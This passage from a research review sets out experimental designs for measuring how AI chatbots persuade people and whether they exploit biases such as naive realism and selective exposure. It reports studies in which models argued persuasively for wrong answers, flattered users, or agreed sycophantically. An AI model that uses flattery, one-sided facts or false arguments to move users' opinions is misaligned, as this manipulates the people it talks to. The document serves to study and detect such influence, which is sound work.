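Removal designs avoid measuring bias at all. Researchers start with a conversation that persuades people, take out one feature and see how much of the effect disappears. Costello and colleagues did this with conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory he or she believed, a model restated it as a single sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking to a chatbot that argued against it. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. These are the results for the original conversation and five variations:

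| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| Just the Facts: the AI must inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise: the AI must be as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| Adversarial: participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt: participants are told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No Facts: the AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

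Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the original. The concise chatbot wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but its effect was no smaller. The second experiment used GPT-5.2 with 903 people. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4.

The overt version is the most direct test of naive realism. If people trusted the chatbot because it seemed to have no side, announcing its aim should have made it less persuasive. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. Costello and colleagues say that their comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. This shows that apparent neutrality isn't responsible for most of the effect, but they would probably have missed a 3-point bias. Their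 pooled data from three experiments suggest a modest role for trust. Each extra point of trust in AI, measured beforehand on a seven-point scale, was associated with 2.1 points more belief change, though people with low trust still changed their beliefs by more than 10 points.

The No Facts instruction also did more than remove facts. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that it removed sources and precision too. It also led the model to tell more stories, and in 91% of its first messages the model asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The result shows that such messages persuade far less than evidence does, but not what flattery, or a hint that the other side is biased, would add to the evidence.

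Argyle and colleagues compared whole strategies. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on how far teachers' own politics belong in the classroom. It used one of four methods:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's answers at the start of the survey
- a six-turn argument
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out the person's own reasons for changing

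The researchers expected the methods to work in that order, from weakest to strongest. Instead, most moved people by about the same amount, between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the interview was often the weakest. The study could detect differences of about 2 points, so tailoring probably added little. But the tailoring relied on demographic and political details, and Argyle and colleagues say that harder-to-obtain information might matter more. A person's degree of naive realism would be an example.

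Other work on tailoring has produced conflicting results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 finding that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive with a 2025 finding that personalisation made little difference. Neither result would settle whether a bias was responsible, because comparing tailored and untailored messages is only the first half of the exploitation contrast.

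Argyle and colleagues also asked participants how reasonable and worthy of respect they found people who disagreed with them. Participants moved closer to their opponents on policy, but they thought better of them only after the two kinds of conversation about education. A test that measures only policy views would therefore miss a chatbot's effect on how people see their opponents, which is a large part of naive realism.

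Another approach keeps the message but ensures that it gives no evidence about whether its source is truthful. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes an experiment on whether people trust a source more when they like what it tells them. Suppose Nadia guesses how much trade shops lost in a city that introduced a charge, and picks a figure that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. A chatbot then tells her that the true loss was greater, and she estimates how likely the chatbot is to be truthful. Because she considered "greater" and "smaller" equally likely, neither answer gives her evidence about the chatbot's truthfulness. If she trusts it more after hearing "greater", the increase comes from motivated reasoning.

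In the model behind the experiment, a person's new belief, expressed in log odds, is

old belief + evidence + φ × (how much more attractive it is to believe the source).

The design sets the evidence term to zero, so any systematic change in trust reflects φ, which is zero for someone who follows the rules of probability. The experiment found motivated reasoning, and a replication confirmed it. The method works best with short factual messages, so it would need considerable adaptation for a long conversation about whether a policy is fair.

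### Facts may do most of the work

These results strengthen the objection, already raised by Hackenburg and colleagues' findings, that models persuade mainly by supplying apparent facts. People of different politics also seem to respond to information in much the same way. In 20 survey experiments reported by Coppock (2016), people shifted their views slightly in the direction of the information they received, regardless of their background or initial opinion. No group, whether defined by demographics, prior attitudes or both, moved the opposite way, and in most cases the changes lasted at least ten days. In his later book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that partisans on both sides update roughly in parallel. If he is right, an evaluator should expect an exploitation contrast near zero unless they have a specific reason not to.

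Parallel updating describes the neutral column of the earlier table, where both groups shift by 5 points. A positive contrast requires the groups to shift by different amounts in the fitted column. Coppock provides little evidence on whether they would, because his groups differed in demographics and opinions rather than in the strength of a bias. A test of naive realism would also have to include strong cues about which group the sender belongs to, whereas Argyle and colleagues summarise this line of research as finding that information persuades when such cues are absent.

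The information in a persuasive message can also be false. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. It won agreement in 42% of conversations, while a bare message that the wrong answer was correct succeeded only 17% of the time. The explanations therefore accounted for much of the model's success, although they supported a false conclusion. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave models an estimated advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. People who are unsure of a subject apparently can't tell good evidence from bad evidence that is fluently presented.

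The way a model presents its answers also affects how much they persuade. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the detail and confidence of an AI's answers in an experiment. Detailed answers persuaded more, and moderately confident answers persuaded more than those that sounded unsure or very sure. In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the model's first message contained flattery. The model chose when to flatter, so this correlation doesn't establish that flattery persuades, but it is a reason to test flattery by random assignment.

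The hardest case for the objection is a one-sided choice of true facts. Suppose there are ten equally good studies of driver charges, and shops lost trade in five of them. A chatbot that opposes the charge accurately describes only those five. A reader who assumes they are a fair sample will reason sensibly to the wrong conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about rational persuasion, with the example of someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. Poor information is enough to explain such mistakes. The reader is also biased if they would have asked about the missing studies had the five supported the charge.

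Whether people ask what a speaker has left out depends on what they think the speaker is trying to do. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains why a weak argument in favour of something can turn people against it. Listeners who expect an advocate to use the best evidence available take a weak argument as a sign that there is nothing better, but listeners who think the speaker is neutral have no reason to infer this. People are therefore less likely to hold omissions against a chatbot that seems neutral than against an obvious advocate, and naive realism would make the chatbot seem most neutral to people who already agree with it.

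The exploitation contrast can't detect this kind of influence, because it requires both messages to contain the same facts. A separate test could randomly assign each participant to read either the five studies in which shops lost trade or the five in which they did not. A random half would also learn that the chatbot had picked the studies to support one side. A fair-minded reader should then discount the evidence about equally whichever side it supports. If people with a strong bias discount it less when it supports their own view, the selection is exploiting the bias, even though every statement is true.

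### Yardsticks for acceptable influence

After measuring a model's influence, researchers still have to judge whether that influence is acceptable. For conspiracy theories and reasoning questions, one test is whether people ended up closer to the truth. This test doesn't work for the driver charge, since residents may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether drivers should pay.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging a model against the way informed discussion changes people's minds. They use Deliberative Polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. People who disagree about policy can agree that this is a fair way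 to change someone's mind.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics such as voting reform, energy, taxes and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter of the participants talked about travel, and the rest discussed a set of proposals with a model that had no instruction to persuade them. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support among the participants who discussed them too (*p* = .02 for the political questions and .01 for those about AI). The travel group showed no such pattern.

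The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but it barely changed after the conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although this increase was not clearly different from the change in the travel group (*p* = .07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

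The spread of opinion is more useful than the average for detecting exploitation. Suppose a proposal gains 1 point in a Deliberative Poll because everyone warms to it a little. A chatbot that moves supporters up by 3 points and an equal number of opponents down by 1 would produce the same average change while pushing the two sides apart. Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations and polls moved opinion in similar directions within each party and among people with similar initial views. This counts against the simplest version of the worry that chatbots divide people in this way, but the study did not sort people by the strength of a bias.

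The yardstick has other limits, most of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Experts choose the briefing materials and can't be perfectly neutral in doing so. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might use information that the poll's participants didn't have, and it would then be wrong to penalise it for departing from their views. People can also reach the same opinion in different ways. If a chatbot flattered residents into the view that a Deliberative Poll would have led them to, it would do well on this yardstick, but the exploitation contrast could still be 3 points.

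## Letting participants choose: testing for selective exposure

The exploitation contrast compares how much a message persuades the people who receive it. A model that exploits selective exposure can also gain influence by attracting people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere and by keeping them in the conversation. To detect this, researchers have to let participants choose a persuader and decide when to leave, and treat those choices as results. They also need some random assignment, because people who choose a persuader differ from people who avoid it.

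### Three choices to record

Participants can choose which source to consult, what to ask it and when to leave.

Suppose researchers let residents who have a view on the driver charge choose among three chatbots. A shopkeepers' association that opposes the charge runs the first, a group that supports it runs the second, and the third suggests recipes. If 45% pick the chatbot on their own side, 25% pick the one on the other side and 30% pick the recipes, then 64% of those who picked a political chatbot chose the one that agreed with them. Without the recipe chatbot, people who avoid politics would have had to pick a side, and their arbitrary choices would have made the figure a less accurate measure of the preference for agreement.

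Ratings are a poor substitute for this choice, because someone may think highly of a chatbot that agrees with them and still consult another one. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a topic such as space exploration with a GPT-5 model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. The researchers describe this as a preference for models that agree, but participants did not choose between models.

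People can steer a conversation through the questions they ask. Nadia might ask how much trade shops lost, or whether traffic fell, and researchers can count how many of her questions lean towards her own side. Her first question is the best measure of her own preference, because she writes it before the chatbot has replied. If the chatbot ends each answer by offering more evidence against the charge and she accepts, her later questions are partly a result of those offers.

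Finally, a test of selective exposure has to count early exits as an outcome, not as missing data. Suppose researchers randomly assign opponents of the charge to a chatbot that argues for it or one that argues against it. If 30% leave the first after one reply and 12% leave the second, the 18-point difference measures selective exposure, provided that the chatbots are equally clear, polite and brief. If those who leave the first chatbot early don't change their minds and the rest move by 10 points, its average effect is 7 points. Dropping the early leavers from the analysis would raise that estimate to 10 points and remove the evidence of selective exposure.

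Participants who leave the chat should stay in the study. A button can let them end the conversation at any time and go straight to the final questions, for the same pay. The researchers then compare the full groups assigned to each chatbot, however long each person stayed.

Many experiments prevent participants from leaving early. Eder and colleagues' participants could not move on for the first three minutes. *Generative Echo Chamber* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) required participants to ask at least three questions. In its pilot studies, people quickly disengaged from a chatbot so biased that it gave opinions instead of answers, so the researchers toned it down. This made sense for their purposes, but in a study of whether people leave, the disengagement would have been a finding, because it suggests that a heavy-handed persuader loses its audience.

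### Uptake and the average effect

Uptake is the share of people who use a persuader when they have a choice. Suppose a chatbot argues for the driver charge, and 20% of residents would open it. Most of them already support the charge, so their support can't rise much, and a conversation shifts them by only 4 points. A conversation would shift the other 80%, who wouldn't open the chatbot, by 11.5 points.

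Suppose 20% of participants would choose to use a chatbot that shifts their views by 4 points, and the other 80% would avoid it but would shift by 11.5 points if they used it. In a forced-exposure test, everyone uses the chatbot, and the average effect is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 11.5 = 10 points. Under free choice, only the 20% use it, so the average shift across the population is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points.

Now suppose the developer presents the chatbot more congenially, as "a guide for people who are fed up with the council", without changing its arguments. Another 40% of residents open it, all from the group that would have avoided it.

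| Test | Who talks to the chatbot | Average effect on all residents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced exposure | Everyone | 10 |
| Free choice, plain presentation | 20% | 0.8 |
| Free choice, congenial presentation | 60% | 5.4 |

The new presentation makes the chatbot nearly seven times as influential (0.8 + 0.4 × 11.5 = 5.4), but the result of the forced-exposure test is 10 points both before and after the change.

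This calculation assumes that the effects within each group stay constant. The newcomers may be more resistant than their group's average, or may feel tricked when a chatbot that sounded like an ally argues for the council's plan. If they moved by 5 points instead of 11.5, the total would be 2.8. The new presentation could also raise trust in the chatbot, making its arguments more persuasive. The calculation also treats people who stay away as unaffected, although they may hear the chatbot's arguments from a neighbour.

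Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by randomly assigning the presentation. They show half the participants the plain version and half the congenial one, let everyone decide whether to open the chatbot, and then ask everyone about the charge, including those who declined. With the standard deviation of 20 points from the earlier examples, about 300 people in each group would be enough to detect the 4.6-point difference. Higher uptake alone doesn't show selective exposure, since a brighter button might also raise it. To separate the two, the researchers would need a third presentation that is just as friendly but doesn't hint at a political side. They should also check whether the political hint attracts more people among those who strongly preferred their own side in an earlier choice of articles.

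### Recording preferences before assignment

To predict what a change in uptake would do, researchers need the separate effects of 4 and 11.5 points, not just the average of 10. With only two options, the chatbot or nothing, they can work these out from three randomly assigned groups: one that has to use the chatbot, one that can't, and one that chooses. Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski showed in 2011 that combining forced exposure with free choice makes this possible. The free-choice group differs from the group without the chatbot only because some of its members opened it, so

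free choice − no chatbot = uptake × effect among choosers.

The 0.8 points come from the 20% of residents who opt in, an average of 4 points each. The forced group differs from the free-choice group only because it includes people who would have stayed away, so the remaining 9.2 points come from the other 80% of residents, an average of 11.5 points each.

This method fails when participants have a third option. Among people assigned to a chatbot that supports the charge, some would have picked the opposing chatbot and others the recipes. The subtraction gives only the average effect across these two groups, but a researcher studying selective exposure needs the effect on each group separately.

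De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, solved this problem by asking people for their preference first. They recruited 7,298 Americans for an experiment on partisan media, using articles under the names of Fox News, which leans right, MSNBC, which leans left, and the Food Network. It had five steps:

1. Participants said which of the three sources they would choose to read.
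2. They answered unrelated questions and did distraction tasks, so that their first answer would have less influence on what they did later.
3. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to forced exposure and half to free choice.
4. Those under forced exposure read a randomly assigned article, and the others read the one they picked.
5. Everyone answered the same questions about marijuana.

The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical except for passages against or for legalising marijuana. The Food Network articles were about grocery shopping.

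The free-choice half shows selective exposure. Among Republicans, 61% chose Fox and 12% chose MSNBC. Among Democrats, 45% chose MSNBC and 24% chose Fox. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), people who preferred and read Fox scored 0.16 higher than those who preferred and read MSNBC. This gap reflects both the effect of the articles and differences that existed before anyone read them.

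The forced half separates the two. For each source *c*, the researchers want to know

E[*Y*(Fox) − *Y*(MSNBC) | *C* = *c*],

the average difference between a person's opinion after reading Fox and after reading MSNBC, among people who would choose *c*. Reading Fox made people who preferred entertainment about 0.04 more conservative, and people who preferred Fox about 0.035 more conservative. Among people who preferred MSNBC, the estimate was 0.018 and not statistically significant. These estimates are too close together to rank the groups with confidence. If people who preferred each partisan source read the other side's article instead, the 0.16 gap would shrink to about 0.10. Most of the gap therefore came from who chose each source, rather than from what they read that day. Experiments on three other topics produced similar patterns.

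One of the design's two main assumptions is that an article has the same effect whether people choose it or the researchers assign it. The data support this, since people who chose an article answered similarly to people who said they preferred its source and were randomly assigned it.

The other assumption is that people would choose the source they say they prefer. Between 81% and 84% of the free-choice group picked the source they had named earlier. Even random mismatches between stated and actual choices make the groups look more alike than they are. In the driver-charge example, if 18% of the people who say they would open the chatbot wouldn't, and an equal number who say they wouldn't open it would, the apparent effects are about 5.4 and 11.2 points instead of 4 and 11.5.

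Mismatches between stated preferences and actual choices could bias the results more if they aren't random, so de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated how large the problem would have to be to overturn their findings. They first assumed nothing about people whose choices would differ from their stated preferences, and calculated the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data. None of the persuasion effects was statistically significant under this approach. They then assumed that people who state a preference for a source and people who actually choose it differ in average opinion by at most ρ. Among people who preferred entertainment, the effect of 0.04 could be zero once ρ reached 0.02, or 0.01 after allowing for sampling error. The researchers conclude that their findings hold under reasonable but not large violations of the assumption that mismatches are random. However,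 a hundredth of the scale is a small margin when about one person in six chooses differently. The evidence of selective exposure doesn't depend on this assumption, because it comes from actual choices.

The design's main drawback is that it needs a large sample. Half of the 7,298 participants chose what to read, and the rest were assigned a source, about 1,200 to each. If stated preferences split the same way as choices, each combination of assigned source and preference had roughly 340 to 500 people. When the researchers tried offering several kinds of entertainment, so many people picked entertainment that the study would have needed a much larger sample.

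In the driver-charge example, researchers need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 10 points. To have the same chance of detecting the 4-point effect among choosers, they need 392 choosers in each group. Only one resident in five is a chooser, so they have to recruit 1,960 residents per group, or 7,840 in all when half the sample is given a free choice. If they haven't recorded preferences, they have to infer the 4 points from a 0.8-point difference, which takes 9,800 people per group. If only 1% of residents were choosers, they would need 39,200 people per group with recorded preferences and nearly 4 million without.

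A short preliminary survey can reduce the expense. Researchers ask a large pool of people for their preferences, invite everyone who would choose the persuader but only some of the others, and then weight the groups to match their shares of the pool. If almost nobody would choose the persuader, researchers can instead ask each person for the smallest payment that would make the conversation worthwhile, and then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the person's figure, they have the conversation and receive the drawn price. Exaggerating can't raise the payment, so people have good reason to answer honestly. The researchers can then see whether the persuasion effect differs between more and less reluctant people.

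### One-sided questions

Sharma and colleagues measured the second kind of choice, what people ask. In their first experiment, 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, before writing a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic.

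Each person's score was the percentage of their queries that supported their view minus the percentage that went against it. Someone with three supportive queries and two opposing ones would score 20%. The average was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the plain chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. Since people made about three and a half queries each, an average of 15% means that every two people together made roughly one more supportive query than opposing queries.

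This doesn't show that chatbot users were more selective overall. Search-engine users also chose which results to open, and they opened an average of 4.5 articles from their own side and 3.3 from the other. On roughly the same scoring, their clicks favoured their own side by about 15%, so they may have expressed their preference at a different point. A test that compares a chatbot with another kind of source therefore has to measure selection at every point where people can choose information.

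The chatbot's own slant made a larger difference. In the second experiment, the researchers instructed some chatbots to favour the user's view and others to oppose it, and limited the documents to match. The average score was 42.9% with an agreeing chatbot, 12.3% with an opposing one and 15.6% with a neutral one. The largest difference, about 31 percentage points, was between agreeing and opposing chatbots. Only that comparison was fully randomised, because the neutral group came from the first experiment. Participants noticed the opposing chatbot's bias but did not rate the agreeing one as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

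Some of the supportive questions were replies to the chatbot. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities (cities that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement). The result shows that an agreeable chatbot can lead people to ask for more supportive information, but not whether they would have chosen that chatbot themselves. Scoring first and later questions separately would help distinguish people's own preferences from the chatbot's influence.

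The effects on opinion were weaker. In the first experiment, the type of system made no significant difference to people's attitudes or to the balance of their essays, though chatbot users showed a larger gap between their agreement with two new articles, one on each side. In the second, people who used the agreeing chatbot moved 0.27 points further towards their original view on a six-point scale, while those who used the neutral one did not move on average. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .053).

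These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, when chatbots that search for information were new to most people. Three years of practice may have changed how people phrase their questions. The essay task may also have encouraged balance by making opposing information useful. The scoring method is still a good starting point for a new test.

### Reaching people outside the laboratory

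A campaign has to get people to open a chatbot before the chatbot can change their views. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Fixed-claim tests measure only acceptance. The study used older models than the 2026 comparison of chatbots with an advocate's video, which was by three of the same researchers.

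Its two survey experiments, with 5,198 and 5,267 people, measured acceptance. Chatbots running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as videos did. In the first experiment, both the chatbots and the videos raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

For the first step, the researchers tried to recruit people and recorded the cost. They placed advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot, first for nothing and then for $1. They also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Dividing the cost of each conversation by the 5-point lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded voter:

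| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 invitation on Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The ranking depends on the assumption that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey but the video would not. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain in real life, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At 14%, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The researchers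 acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people on Prolific engaged with it more readily than people on Meta did.

The recruitment figures are more useful than the costs for planning a test of choice. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 102 (about 1%) wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. The median participant in the survey experiments wrote four. If the chatbot had the full 5-point effect on each of the 73 people who wrote at least two messages, the average effect on everyone who saw the invitation would be about 0.04 points, close to the 0.05 points that the researchers assumed for the video.

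That uptake applies to an unfamiliar chatbot in an advertisement. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbot services had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A persuader working through a chatbot that people already use would not need to recruit them, and the choices that mattered would be what users asked and when they stopped.

How people feel about an invitation may also affect whether they accept the next one. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026). Each person then read about a campaign that took a different position and wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would send a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform people or change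 their minds.

Whether the campaign used a person or a chatbot did not significantly affect people's willingness to take part, which averaged 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom. It did affect the other five outcomes, which a campaign would miss if it counted only sign-ups. People considered the chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom of opinion, and they thought less of the organisation behind it. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns, by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.50 in the United Kingdom.

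In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to the chatbot, relative to a human campaigner, when asked whether they would take part. The pattern in the United States was similar but not statistically significant. A chatbot might therefore reach some people who would turn a canvasser away.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description, so participants never had to decide whether to start a real conversation. The average of 3.6 on a seven-point scale can't be converted into an uptake rate. The campaign also always disagreed with the participant, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Adding a campaign on the participant's own side and a real button to start the conversation would make the experiment a test of selective exposure.

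### How free-choice tests fail

Almost any persuader can look popular when participants have few alternatives. In de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues' free-choice group, about 70% chose partisan news when the only alternative was one article about groceries. On Meta, where the alternative was everything else on the screen, about 1% of people accepted a paid invitation to talk politics with a chatbot. An experiment with a short menu can still show that one presentation attracts more people than another, but researchers need field data to estimate how many people would use the chatbot in ordinary life. At a minimum, the menu should include something non-political that participants might enjoy.

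Payment also keeps people in conversations they would otherwise abandon. Participants may worry that leaving early will cost them their fee, or see no benefit in leaving if the next page is another questionnaire. Researchers can promise the full fee in advance and let people spend the remaining time on something else, such as a video or a puzzle. If almost nobody leaves either chatbot, participants had too little reason to leave, so the result isn't evidence that selective exposure is absent. A pilot with a deliberately tedious chatbot would show whether participants are willing to leave at all.

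People who have just stated their opinion of the driver charge can easily guess the study's purpose if the chatbots they choose between are labelled "a chatbot that agrees with you" and "a chatbot that disagrees with you". Some will choose the second to appear open-minded. It is better to ask about the charge among several other issues, put unrelated tasks between those questions and the choice, and identify each chatbot as people would meet it in life, by its name and who runs it. Concealing the purpose in this way raises questions of consent.

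Realistic labels also have a drawback, because they convey more than a political side. Nadia might avoid the newspaper's chatbot because she expects it to disagree with her, or because the newspaper's website is slow. Researchers can separate these reasons by randomly assigning different labels to the same chatbot. If opponents of the charge open it more often under the shopkeepers' name and supporters open it more often under the newspaper's, the quality of the chatbot can't explain the difference. The labels may still differ in how expert they sound, so researchers should run a pilot and ask people with no view on the charge which source they expect to know more about it.

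## Perceived bias and objectivity: testing for naive realism

People who choose a chatbot because it agrees with them may also think they have chosen the fair one. Counting their choices won't reveal this, and asking them whether the chatbot is biased isn't enough, because a chatbot that people call biased may really be biased. Psychologists studying the news in the 1980s faced the same problem and dealt with it by showing identical coverage to people on opposite sides of a conflict.

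### The hostile media experiment

In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, and much of the news coverage concerned how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper recruited 144 Stanford students within six weeks of the killings. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. They all watched the same 36 minutes of American network news and rated it from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

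The pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students rated it 6.7, so each group thought it favoured the other side. Both groups had watched the same tapes, so the 3.8-point difference must have come from the viewers.

Vallone and colleagues found two reasons why pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students rated the bias of the coverage differently. The groups judged it by different standards, since people who think the evidence overwhelmingly favours their side will find an even-handed report unfair. They also disagreed about what they had seen. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. The groups' ratings of bias still differed after the researchers adjusted for this disagreement, so both reasons seem to have contributed.

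An earlier telephone survey was harder to interpret. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, two-thirds of 160 voters said the media had been fair, and 89% of those who disagreed thought the bias was against their own candidate. Vallone and colleagues suspected that some of the satisfied voters had been following coverage they agreed with. Selective exposure can therefore hide naive realism, so a test of perceived bias should assign people to a source, even though a test of selective exposure has to let them choose.

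The choice of issue matters too. After the election, the researchers ran several pilot studies with articles about the candidates and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few participants still cared. A test on mild topics like those Anthropic chose for its early persuasion experiment would probably find little perceived bias either. On both sides, students who rated themselves as better informed about the conflict saw more bias against their own side.

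### The perceived-bias gap

The students watched a mixture of facts and arguments, but a persuasive chatbot usually argues for one side. A test of chatbots therefore needs two of them, one for the charge on drivers and one against it. Researchers assign supporters and opponents of the charge to one or the other at random, then ask them to rate how biased it was from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The perceived-bias gap is

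average rating of the disagreeing chatbot − average rating of the agreeing chatbot.

If participants rate the disagreeing chatbot 60 and the agreeing one 25, the gap is 35 points.

The two chatbots have to be equally one-sided, which is difficult to arrange exactly. Fortunately, small differences cancel out if the researchers calculate the gap separately for each side and then average the two results. Suppose the chatbot that supports the charge is really a little more slanted:

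| Participants | Disagreeing chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the charge | 65 | 20 | 45 |
| Supporters of the charge | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| Average of the two sides | 60 | 25 | 35 |

The more slanted chatbot disagrees with opponents, which widens their gap by 10 points, and agrees with supporters, which narrows theirs by 10. The average gap is still 35, provided that both sides notice real slant equally well and are weighted equally, even if one has more participants. A researcher who tested only opponents would have reported a gap of 45.

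Independent ratings of slant are still necessary to show whether the 25 given to the agreeing chatbot was too generous or the 60 given to the other was too harsh. People who call themselves neutral may not be the best raters. In the hostile media experiment, the neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question. Vallone and colleagues warned against concluding that the pro-Israeli students were right, since American opinion generally favoured Israel and the neutral students may have leaned the same way without realising. The better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two camps. A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, reading transcripts without knowing which chatbot wrote them, would be safer.

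Researchers can also check a chatbot's slant by asking it opposite questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that responds encouragingly whether it is asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Such a chatbot has no fixed position and would soon agree with the participant, so it would be unsuitable as the disagreeing chatbot.

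Naive realism explains only part of a 35-point gap. Suppose Nadia has read ten studies of driver charges, and shops lost trade in eight of them. A chatbot that describes only those eight leaves out two studies, while one that describes only the other two leaves out eight, so she has good reason to call the second more biased. Researchers can allow for this by asking people beforehand how they think the evidence divides, then comparing people who gave similar answers. They should also ask people why they think a chatbot said what it did. Someone who thinks it lacked information is at an earlier stage of Ross and Ward's three tenets than someone who thinks its makers rigged it.

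The gap may be smaller for chatbots than for the news. Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave partisans the same text about genetically modified food, presented as either a newspaper story or a student's essay, and only the newspaper version seemed hostile. One explanation is that people worry more about a slanted source when it reaches a large audience. A private conversation may feel more like the essay, unless participants know that a newspaper or a campaign runs the chatbot.

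### From perceived fairness to persuasion

The gap measures a bias in the audience. To find out whether a chatbot can exploit that bias, researchers have to vary how fair the chatbot seems and test whether it persuades more people when it seems fairer.

Suppose the disagreeing chatbot tells a random half of participants that they are clearly able to look at the question objectively. The other half receive the same facts and an unrelated remark of the same length. The average bias rating is 60 in the group that gets the unrelated remark and 45 in the group told they can be objective, so the perceived-bias gap shrinks from 35 points to 20. The average shift in opinion rises from 5 points to 7.

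Because the researchers assigned the remark at random, they can conclude that it caused both changes, but not that the first change caused the second, since other explanations would produce the same four numbers. The compliment may have put people in a better mood, so that they read the replies more carefully and also gave kinder ratings. Or it may have persuaded them by some other route, and people who had just changed their minds may have preferred to think they had listened to a fair source.

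People's bias ratings depend on more than the remark. An open-minded participant may see less bias and also change his mind more easily, whatever the chatbot says about him. So the common response, which is to compare people who gave the same rating and see whether the remark still makes a difference, doesn't solve the problem.

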